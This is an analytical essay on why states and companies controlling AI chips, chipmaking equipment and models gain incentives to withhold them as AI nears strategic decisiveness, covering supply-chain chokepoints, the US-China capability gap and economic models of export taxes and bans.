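# Why incentives to restrict access to AI inputs grow as AI nears strategic decisiveness

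## AI inputs, the actors that control them, and the argument in outline

The inputs to advanced AI are specialised chips, the machines that make those chips, data centres, electricity, data, skilled people and, increasingly, existing AI models that help to build new ones. A few companies and governments control some of these inputs tightly enough to decide who else gets them. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and in June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two models from the American developer Anthropic.

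A common explanation for such refusals is that the stakes are high. If AI comes close to deciding who wins a war or leads the world economy, a supplier that equips a rival risks losing far more than it earns from the sale, so the case for refusing should get stronger as AI improves. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on several separate claims about technology, profit and how rivals react, any of which could be false. The analysis starts with the supply chain because an actor can withhold an input only if it has that input and others cannot easily get it elsewhere.

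### The supply chain and its holders

Compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI, is the easiest input to withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains that a chip is a physical object with finite capacity, so whoever holds it can deny others access. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold. Anyone can copy a published paper for free, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people and trained models fall in between. A government can deny a visa, and a developer can keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) on its own servers, but staff can change jobs and thieves can copy the weights.

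The physical chain starts with chipmaking equipment, a market worth $136.2 billion in 2025 according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The Dutch company ASML took $27.5 billion of that, about a fifth, ahead of Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. ASML is also the world's only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Caixin Global (2026) counts 48 of them for all of 2025. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer that ASML turns away has no other supplier. This makes EUV lithography a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that a buyer cannot quickly replace them. Some analysts think other methods could produce high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently. Turning buyers away also means losing revenue. China brought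 in 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026, a drop that Caixin Global attributes to US export restrictions and shifts in the market.

Nvidia, an American company, dominates AI chip design. Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip, above 90%, based on estimates from 2021 to 2023. That figure overstates Nvidia's share of all AI chips, because some of the largest buyers design their own. *Who owns the world's compute?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google holds about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that around three quarters of Google's holding runs on its in-house chips. Those chips therefore provide about 19% of the total, and Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei supply further chips that Nvidia didn't design. Nvidia also depends heavily on four or five customers, which account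 for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures reported by Epoch AI.

Nvidia and Google don't manufacture their own chips. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, usually TSMC in Taiwan. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5%, Samsung's at 5.9% and that of China's SMIC at 5.4%. Those shares include older and simpler chips. TSMC's share of advanced chips has been higher, at roughly 90% in 2020 according to Sastry and colleagues. By mid-2026, AI orders had completely filled its 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre production lines. While the shortage lasts, TSMC could refuse to supply a customer and sell the same capacity to the next one in the queue, so refusing would cost it little.

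AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The order can change fast, since Samsung had only 15% a year earlier. In DRAM, the broader class of working memory, China's CXMT went from 4% to 10% over the same year. Its share then slipped to 9% in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Counterpoint thinks it could fall further once the Korean firms start shipping the next generation of high-bandwidth memory.

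Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to estimates by Epoch AI. The figures for Chinese companies in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* are probably too low because they leave out smuggled chips. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the combined share of the United States and China at about 90%. They call these two countries producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states.

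Data centres also need power, and a regulator or grid operator often controls access to it. According to Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the Irish regulator now requires new sites to provide matching generation or storage. But a company that cannot get a grid connection in Dublin can look for one in another country, so power is more a local constraint than a global chokepoint.

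The developers of AI models and their users are at the end of the chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The estimates have wide ranges, and those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, which sells rival models.

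Access is hardest to restrict at the stage of the models themselves. A developer that offers a model only over the internet can cut off a user at will, but several Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government test of one such model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. On a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading American models got to step 28.5. A user without access to the best American models can therefore still get a weaker but quite useful one.

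Most of the holders along this chain are companies, and all of them operate under some government's law. A compute-holding actor is a state or company that controls enough chips, chip production or data-centre capacity to grant or refuse access to others. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call a state's use of this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". Their 2019 paper of that name argues that global networks of finance, information and production tend to concentrate much of their traffic in a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the domestic institutions to use it, can monitor what passes through or cut an adversary off. Their best-known cases are the SWIFT system for messages between banks and the internet.

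The AI supply chain fits this description well. Marciniak makes the related point that control over AI bottlenecks may give states and corporations power that does not derive from military superiority. But Farrell and Newman mainly explain who is able to cut others off. A state that is able to may not want to, because every refusal loses a sale and gives customers a reason to look for another supplier. The argument about the stakes of AI is an attempt to explain when a state would want to.

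### Forms and purposes of withholding

Withholding means refusing, capping, delaying or conditioning another actor's access to an AI input. An outright ban is the bluntest of these measures, which differ in cost and in how easily the supplier can reverse them.

- A ban rules out sales to a buyer or a country. US controls on chipmaking equipment for China date from 2019 and those on AI chips from 2022, according to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a study from a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
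- A licence requirement leaves the government to decide case by case. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models took this form. A licence that officials nearly always refuse is a ban in practice.
- A cap limits the quantity. In January 2025 the Biden administration set caps on compute exports to most countries in the world, which the Trump administration later rescinded.
- Country tiers give different buyers different rules. The January 2025 framework combined tiers with its caps: close allies faced few limits, most countries faced a ceiling, and China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced near-total refusal.
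- Revocable rental lets a customer use chips or models without ever possessing them. The owner keeps the hardware and can end access later, which makes renting a way to sell now and keep the option of withholding.
- Internal use means that a developer trains a model and keeps it for its own research or products. Outsiders may not know that there is anything to ask for.

Any of these can come with conditions. CNAS describes a 2025 agreement under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with the security measures still under negotiation at the time. This is a very large sale, but it is also a form of withholding if the security measures impose real limits.

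Actors withhold technology to stay ahead of a rival or to keep a dangerous capability away from criminals, terrorists or reckless users. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, find both purposes in the history of export controls. During the Cold War, the United States restricted trade in advanced conventional military technology to keep its side stronger than the Soviet one. But Washington and Moscow worked together to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to their own allies. A supplier protecting its lead is concerned with the buyer's position in the race. If the aim is to prevent misuse, the supplier looks at what the buyer might do with the technology, and may worry as much about a friendly country with poor security as about a hostile one.

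A single measure can serve both aims, and officials have reason to cite whichever sounds better. For example, Woodward and Rogoyski write that the ostensible ground for the June 2026 order was cyber security, yet it applied to foreign persons everywhere, including citizens of allied states. More capable models are more dangerous if misused, so access would probably tighten as AI improves even if no states were competing. A trend towards restriction is therefore weak evidence that rivalry is the cause. Better evidence would be a supplier that refuses a careful competitor while serving less careful buyers who do not threaten its position.

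### Strategic decisiveness

Strategic decisiveness is the degree to which a lead in AI determines the outcome of a contest between states or companies. Suppose two states each have a 50% chance of prevailing in a conflict. If a one-year lead in AI raises the leader's chance to 55%, AI is one advantage among many, but if the same lead raises it to 95%, AI nearly decides the outcome. Decisiveness also depends on the type of contest. A lead could decide a contest over software markets but matter much less in a war between nuclear powers.

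A decisive strategic advantage, at the far end of the scale, is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals, whatever they do. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) applies it to technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The argument about withholding requires only that decisiveness rise, or at least that suppliers believe it is rising, since they have to act on forecasts.

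The word "decisive" is also used more loosely, as when CNAS expects US access to compute to play "a decisive role" in whether the United States leads the world in AI. That claim is about what produces a lead in AI, and it is independent of the claim that such a lead would win anything else.

### The five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. AI may become strategically decisive.
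2. Access to AI inputs, and to compute above all, affects who leads in AI.
3. As decisiveness rises, the loss that a supplier expects from a rival's gain outgrows the profit from selling to that rival.
4. Withholding works in time: it slows the rival before the contest is over.
5. The rival's response does not cancel the gain.

If all five hold, actors that control compute have more reason to withhold it as AI nears strategic decisiveness. If either of the last two fails, the supplier still has a motive to withhold compute, but refusing to sell no longer helps it. Selling might then be better, particularly if sales keep the rival dependent on a supply the seller can cut off later.

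Critics dispute every premise of the argument. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months, which makes compute look less important. DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under US export controls, released a model roughly equal to OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1 came out. CNAS still thinks compute is essential, because advancing the frontier takes exponentially more of it.

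The profit and the loss from selling an AI input can fall on different parties. Nvidia's shareholders profit from a chip sale, while the whole country bears the damage from a stronger rival, so the company and its government can reach opposite conclusions about the same order. Even a government weighing only security has to guess how much one shipment improves the rival's chances.

Refusing to supply chips does not affect those the rival already has, and new controls take time to work. A supplier that waits for clear evidence may therefore start too late if AI becomes decisive quickly. If AI becomes decisive slowly, the rival has years to build domestic production that replaces what it can no longer import. CNAS puts China's state investment fund for this purpose at close to $100 billion.

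The history of export controls gives the most reason for doubt about the rival's response. According to Gallagher and colleagues, denial has "slowed but rarely stopped" determined buyers of weapons-related technology, and it has also spurred them to develop their own. In 2023, they thought the most powerful governments and companies would regard denial-based controls on AI as neither feasible nor desirable. Washington had already decided that such controls were desirable. Their feasibility is harder to judge, because Gallagher and colleagues' doubts about control apply most strongly to software, while the chips and the machines that make them still come from very few suppliers.

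## Whether AI could be strategically decisive and whether compute decides who leads

Refusing to sell chips to a rival makes sense only if AI affects who wins a contest and chips affect who leads in AI. Both conditions depend on timing. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. A lead that short matters little unless the leader can turn it into a lasting advantage before the rival catches up. Some uses of AI could produce an advantage within weeks, while others would probably take decades.

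### Ways a lead could become decisive

In the most dramatic scenario, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, so the leader's progress accelerates and its lead grows. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and the leader starts to advance 1.5 times as fast as the follower. The lead then grows by half a month every month and reaches 13 months after a year. For this to continue, each improvement must lead to the next at least as quickly as the last one did, even though later discoveries tend to be harder, and the follower must be unable to copy the results.

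Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, claims that developers increasingly use AI to build new models, and it expects this feedback loop to speed up as models do more of the research. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggests that the US lead may already be widening for this reason. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls on their access to chips. Its paper also gives a reason to doubt that research will keep accelerating without limit. Finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute because researchers have to test their ideas, so even a company with a million AI researchers would have to ration chips among their experiments.

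If American AI progress were already speeding itself up, the gap with China should be growing quickly on most measures. The gap has stayed under a year, and on one measure from October 2026 it shrank. Chinese developers copy some of what American developers do, which could hide a moderate speed-up but would be less likely to hide a runaway one, at least in the models that companies release.

Cyber operations can produce results much sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. Anthropic says that, with the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A hostile state with sole access could have exploited flaws like these. But an attacker can't use a flaw that the defender has already fixed, so the advantage shrinks once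 defenders have a similar model. For cyber operations to decide a conflict, the attacker would have to disable something important, such as military communications, and achieve its aims before the defender restored it.

In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by security scholars, the political scientist James Fearon writes that this could matter in the short run. He thinks a state could greatly strengthen its conventional forces if it secured its own networks and disabled an adversary's, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides could penetrate each other's systems, he expects that to favor peace slightly, because commanders who can't trust their equipment have reason not to start a complicated operation.

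Weapons development is slower, though how much slower is disputed. Anthropic argues that a government could field a new capability in autonomous targeting or drone coordination within weeks of a model acquiring it, and reports that China's military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. That timeline might be right for software that runs on drones a military already owns, but a new kind of drone needs factories, testing and trained units. Fearon therefore expects the largest military effects to come from a country making its defence industry far more efficient, which he thinks depends more on the quality of its society and government than on AI.

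The last possibility is economic growth. An economy that outgrows an equally large rival by 3% a year is 34% larger after a decade, and one that outgrows it by 10% a year is 2.6 times as large. Either would change the balance of power, but only if the difference lasted for years and the gains didn't spread to the rival through trade and imitation. So far the visible American advantage is in sales. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes on AI risk, puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. But AI companies' revenue is a poor guide to national productivity, because Chinese developers give away many of their models, and the firms that use them may gain a lot without paying.

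### Slow adoption, short leads and deterrence

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the main historical argument that a short lead matters little. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares the industrial revolutions and finds that countries rose more by spreading general-purpose technologies across many industries than by dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes largely to its wide use of machine tools and its large supply of ordinary engineers. Japan later led in consumer electronics but didn't overtake the United States. On this view, the country with the best AI model could lose to one with more firms and workers able to use a slightly worse model.

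Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption is slow because workers must learn new habits, firms must reorganise and regulators must be satisfied that risky uses are safe. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to redesign the whole building around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades too.

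Unlike the maker of an electric motor, an AI developer can deliver a better model to millions of existing users overnight, so the historical cases may overstate the delay for office work and software. They are a better guide to factories, hospitals and armies. Even Anthropic, which ranks model capability first, accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more widely. It also rejects the word "race" because it implies a finish line after which one side has won for good.

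Abiri (2025), a law professor, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI are too short to justify much sacrifice. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He is arguing against dropping safety rules to stay ahead, but his objection applies equally to export controls that cost billions in sales. It is weaker for cyber operations, where a few months of sole access might be enough.

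Nuclear deterrence is a further obstacle, and Fearon considers it the main one. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities even if it loses every battle. To overcome this deterrent, the leader in AI would need either a near-perfect missile defence or a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons. A strike with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would destroy all of them only about 37% of the time. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender can add decoys, hide weapons or deliver them without missiles. An attacker who found one flaw that disabled the rival's entire command network would not need to destroy every weapon, at least temporarily. Fearon proposes isolating those networks much more thoroughly to prevent this.

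In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that greater wealth and better conventional weapons wouldn't let a leader in AI conquer China, Russia or the United States, because they have nuclear weapons. His example is North Korea, whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion even though it has a minuscule economy and about 7% of the population of the United States. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more about the outcome can prevail even with weaker forces.

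This seems to me the most convincing part of the opposing case, but it applies only to vital interests. AI could still help decide a war against a state without nuclear weapons or, as Fearon allows, a fight over marginal territory. A decisive strategic advantage over every rival looks unlikely while nuclear deterrence holds. Lesser forms of decisiveness remain plausible, and a lead of months could matter most in cyber operations and AI research.

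### Why belief is enough

Suppliers act on forecasts, so a government that thinks AI has a 20% chance of proving decisive has the same motive to withhold inputs whether the true chance is 20% or 1%. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, makes the same point about preventive attacks, arguing that what leaders believe about advanced AI matters more for stability than how close it really is.

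*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, accuses Washington of acting on the belief that the first country to get artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The essay calls that outcome speculative in both timing and implications. It argues that treating the outcome as settled leads officials to ignore what AI could do for medicine or green technology in China, and makes cooperation on safety harder. It also says that China's leading developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the country's military. This offers little reassurance if the military can buy or download their models, as Anthropic reports it does.

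An actor could misjudge whether AI is decisive because much of the available information comes from developers, who gain investment and political support if people think their product will transform the world. Officials can also mistake a benchmark score for the ability to use AI across an army or an economy. Unlimited speculation can mislead them too. Fearon observes that if one may imagine any AI capability that physics permits, one can imagine a countermeasure to every defence, and no evidence can settle the matter.

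Secrecy makes this worse. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that China will conceal major breakthroughs and that the United States might learn of them one or two years late. A government that accepts this can't be reassured by seeing no sign of a breakthrough. In the opening paper of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps considers the long, ambiguous period before AGI more dangerous than its arrival for a similar reason.

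A supplier could also err in the other direction. One that reasoned only from electric motors would have been unprepared for Mythos Preview, and might have sold a rival the chips to build something similar. The two sides may disagree about what they are competing for. Mueller thinks China's leaders might be content to follow American developers closely, expecting to put AI to better use. American restrictions could persuade them that the contest is about reaching AGI first, which is roughly what The Cairo Review means when it calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy.

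### How strongly compute predicts capability

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that models trained with more compute do better on tests, and that this relationship has held for over a decade while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. Developers also need compute to run experiments, generate training data and serve customers. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. The correlation between compute and test performance probably overstates the effect of compute alone, because successful companies attract the best researchers as well as the money for chips.

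The comparison between the United States and China is a harder test of whether compute decides who leads. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Other counts give smaller ratios. IAPS put the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75% in 2025 and China's at 15%, or five to one. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025 and 4.6 to 4.8 million in China, or about three to one, which does not account for the better performance of American chips.

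CSIS argues that training a leading model depends on how much compute a single developer can gather, rather than on the national total. It estimates that China already had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and could perhaps match runs of 300,000 to 500,000. If a single model requires millions of chips by 2030, China's smaller total will become a much tighter limit. Compute could therefore matter more later in the decade if training runs keep growing.

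### Better algorithms and older chips

Algorithms and hardware keep improving, so the cost of reaching any given capability falls. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. These falling costs do not necessarily make chips less important, and Pilz and colleagues show why by separating two effects of greater efficiency.

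Suppose a capability takes 16 units of compute at today's efficiency. A leader with 16 units can reach it now, but a follower with 4 cannot. Each time efficiency doubles, the requirement halves, so after two doublings the follower can reach it too. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. By then, the leader's 16 units can do what 64 would have done at the start. This is the performance effect, and it may have given the leader a new capability. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the follower reaches the first capability 16 months after the leader and is still 16 months behind.

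How much the leader gains from extra compute depends on the task. Some capabilities appear suddenly once a model passes a threshold, and the leader has them to itself for a while. In zero-sum fields such as algorithmic trading, being slightly better than an opponent can bring most of the reward. In other tasks, performance hits a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so extra compute doesn't help there and followers catch up. A supplier worried about a rival has more reason to withhold compute if it expects new thresholds than if it expects AI performance to level off.

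Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone shares efficiency improvements equally and that actors use only models they trained themselves. In reality, the largest developers have raised spending fastest and keep some discoveries secret, which widens their lead, though followers can narrow it by downloading open models or copying closed ones.

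A rough calculation suggests how much that narrowing matters. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is four doublings behind. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, and CNAS cites an estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months. Combined, these rates give one doubling about every 3.4 months, so a follower with the same growth rate and algorithms as the leader would be about 14 months behind, roughly twice the gap that 80,000 Hours reports. The doubling times are uncertain, and the calculation treats each country as one developer, so it can't show precisely what explains the difference.

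A shortage of compute might lead to better algorithms. IAPS quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who argues that export controls have pushed Chinese companies to use compute very efficiently and that these companies will be formidable once China makes its own leading chips. IAPS agrees that scarcity pushes companies to be efficient but denies that having less compute is an advantage overall. If it were, universities with few chips would be overtaking AI companies, and they aren't.

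Older equipment can partly substitute for EUV machines. In 2022 the Chinese foundry SMIC used it to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing each layer several times. But producing chips this way in volume is difficult. According to a forecast cited by Anthropic, the chips Huawei produces will have only 4% of the total computing performance of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China's abundant cheap energy helps it run less efficient chips, but it still has to produce enough of them.

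### Distillation and other ways of following

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the cost of finding out what good answers look like. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

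The newsletter ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Its *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes distillation as one of several ways to draft. Followers can also adopt methods that American companies have already proved, buy similar training material more cheaply, read researchers' blog posts or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

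If that estimate is correct, drafting roughly halves the American lead. It can bring a follower close to the leader but offers little help in overtaking, since there is then nobody ahead to copy. The follower also still needs chips to train its own model. Withholding compute while selling unrestricted access to the best models would still allow followers to draft.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

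The most careful public measurement comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, in five fields including software engineering and cyber security, and found the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026). The model looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for them. CFR reports that DeepSeek concedes a lag of three to six months.

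In October 2026, however, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the best Chinese model was 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, compared with 9% in May. Weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models could fall nine months behind.

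| Source | Basis | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests in five fields, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CFR | DeepSeek's own paper on V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Dozens of AI tests | About 6.5 months |
| ChinaTalk | Overall estimate | 6 to 7 months |
| The Business Times | LiveBench scores, October 2026 | 3% |
| Tom's Hardware | Forecast after new restrictions | Up to 9 months |

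The percentages and the months conflict less than they appear to, because scores bunch together near the top of a test and a small difference in points can represent many months of progress. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a difficult cyber test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. The cyber result is the relevant one for a government worried about cyber operations. All these figures leave out models that companies keep for internal use, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

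According to Tom's Hardware, the gap may be widening because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in other Asian countries and because American developers have improved their defences against distillation. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. If the gap does widen over the next year, that will be fairly good evidence that access to AI inputs affects who leads. Artificial Analysis's index gives the best American model 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, but its method changed during the same period, so the early figures should be treated with caution.

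## Why the cost of selling to a rival rises with the stakes

A supplier may do better by selling chips to a rival even if chips affect who leads in AI and a lead in AI affects who wins. It has to weigh a profit this year against a slightly lower chance of winning a contest that may never happen. Economists' models of trade between potential enemies mostly support the claim that refusing to sell becomes more attractive as the stakes rise, but in some cases it becomes less attractive.

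### The break-even rule

Suppose a sale earns a profit π and raises the rival's chance of winning by Δp. Let B be the conflict prize, the value the supplier places on winning rather than losing. Any rise in the rival's chance is an equal fall in the supplier's, so the supplier should sell only if

π > B × Δp

Δp is the difference this sale makes. If a dangerous rival could get the same chips from someone else next week, Δp is close to zero and the supplier has little reason to refuse the sale.

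The prize is hard to measure, but Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, estimate that the United States values winning a conflict with China at 2.5 times its annual GDP. Annual GDP was about $32 trillion by mid-2026, which makes the prize about $80 trillion. This dollar figure will date quickly, since BEA (2026), the US statistics agency, reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 8.0% in the second quarter before adjustment for inflation. If the prize is worth $80 trillion, a sale that earns $20 billion breaks even if it raises China's chance of winning by 0.025 percentage points, or one chance in 4,000. If the sale raises that chance by a full percentage point, the expected loss is $800 billion, 40 times the profit.

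This is only an illustration. Nobody can measure a one-in-4,000 change in the chance of winning a war, so an official who took the rule and the $80 trillion literally would refuse nearly every sale that wasn't plainly harmless. The result depends heavily on the estimated size of the prize, so the source of that estimate matters.

### How Alekseev and Lin estimate the prize

Alekseev and Lin infer how much a government values victory from its military budget. They assume that a government spends on its forces until the last dollar is worth as much there as it would be to a household. A government that spends an extra dollar for a tiny increase in its chance of victory must therefore value victory highly.

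The simplest version counts only current annual budgets. After adjusting for prices, Alekseev and Lin put US military spending at 3.3% of US GDP and China's at about the same level. A 1% increase in the American budget therefore costs 0.033% of GDP. Given the diminishing returns to military strength that they estimate, the extra 1% raises the chance of winning by about 0.125 percentage points when the two sides are equal. Dividing the cost by the gain gives a prize of about 26% of GDP. Allowing for the effect of military spending on wages and prices raises it to 36%.

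The much larger figure of 2.5 times GDP comes from counting weapons that the two countries and their allies already own. Most of a country's strength comes from ships, aircraft and bases it bought years ago, so one year's extra spending adds little to the total. A government that still thinks the spending worthwhile must value victory several times more.

| What counts as military strength | Prize, as share of US GDP | Prize at a GDP of $32 trillion | Rise in rival's chance that cancels $20 billion |
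|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budgets | 36% | $12 trillion | 0.17 points |
| Budgets and own stockpiles | 179% | $57 trillion | 0.035 points |
| The same plus allies' budgets | 197% | $63 trillion | 0.032 points |
| The same plus allies' stockpiles | 249% | $80 trillion | 0.025 points |

Alekseev and Lin chose the largest figure as their baseline, partly because the security environment has worsened since 2018, the year of their data. The dollar amounts in the table assume that the prize has grown in line with the economy since then. The method treats the whole American budget as preparation for a contest with China, which probably makes the estimate too high, because much of that budget pays for commitments in Europe, the Middle East and Korea. The estimate could still be too low for a contest over AI if advanced AI would give the winner more than a conventional war would.

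A supplier that infers the prize from a peacetime budget does not need to multiply that prize by the chance of a conflict, because the budget already reflects that chance.

Even at the lowest estimate of the prize, a shift of less than a fifth of a percentage point in the chance of winning cancels a profit of $20 billion. Commercial profit could justify a sale that clearly helped a rival to win only if the prize were far smaller than any of these estimates.

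A rival should also be willing to pay more for chips as the stakes rise, but the most it would pay for a strategic advantage is its own prize times the same Δp. Alekseev and Lin put China's prize at 139% of US GDP, or about $44 trillion. A shipment that shifts the odds by 0.1 percentage points then costs the United States $80 billion and is worth $44 billion to China, so no price would suit both unless the chips also have at least $36 billion of civilian value. This comparison is fragile, because without the adjustment for wages and prices, China's prize is the larger of the two and a high enough price could compensate the United States. Even then, the seller would capture little of that value, because in practice a chipmaker charges a military buyer roughly what it charges everyone else.

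### Export taxes and bans

Most goods that help a rival's army also have harmless uses, so refusing to sell them blocks those uses too. Alekseev and Lin therefore work out the best tax on exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both military and civilian uses. In their model, each country's government divides its income between household consumption and military strength, and the country's welfare depends partly on its military strength relative to its rival's. Selling an input to the rival harms the seller's country by making the rival's forces cheaper to build. The price agreed between buyer and seller doesn't reflect that harm, and the tax corrects for it.

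Leaving out the ordinary motive to exploit market power, their formula comes roughly to

t = (w × m − h) / s

Here t is the tax as a share of the price the buyer pays, and m is the share of sales that ends up with the rival's military, directly or inside other products. h is the share that returns home in imported goods, and it counts against the tax because the tax makes those goods more expensive for domestic consumers. w is the importance of winning relative to consumption, and s measures how easily the buyer can switch to another supplier.

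Alekseev and Lin illustrate this with American chips sold to China. Out of each dollar of chips, roughly 20 cents goes to the Chinese military and 10 cents comes back to the United States in electronics. If the weight on winning is 0.5, these two effects cancel and the export tax is zero. The tax also depends on s, which measures how easily China can replace American chips. When s is 1, a weight of 1 gives a tax of 10% of the buyer's price, and a weight of 3 gives 50%, which doubles the price. When s is 2.5, a weight of 3 gives only 20%. A higher value on winning therefore calls for a tighter restriction, but less so for goods the rival can make or buy elsewhere.

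With s at 1 and the shares held fixed, the tax reaches 100% of the buyer's price when the weight is 5.5. No finite tax is then high enough, and the best policy is a ban. But a government may ban the good at a much lower weight if it can't tax exports, as in the US, where the Constitution forbids it. If the only choices are free trade and a ban, a ban is the better policy once the ideal tax is high enough, even though it also stops civilian sales that a tax would have allowed. Alekseev and Lin call this a second-best solution. A gradual rise in the stakes can therefore cause a sudden switch from open sales to a ban.

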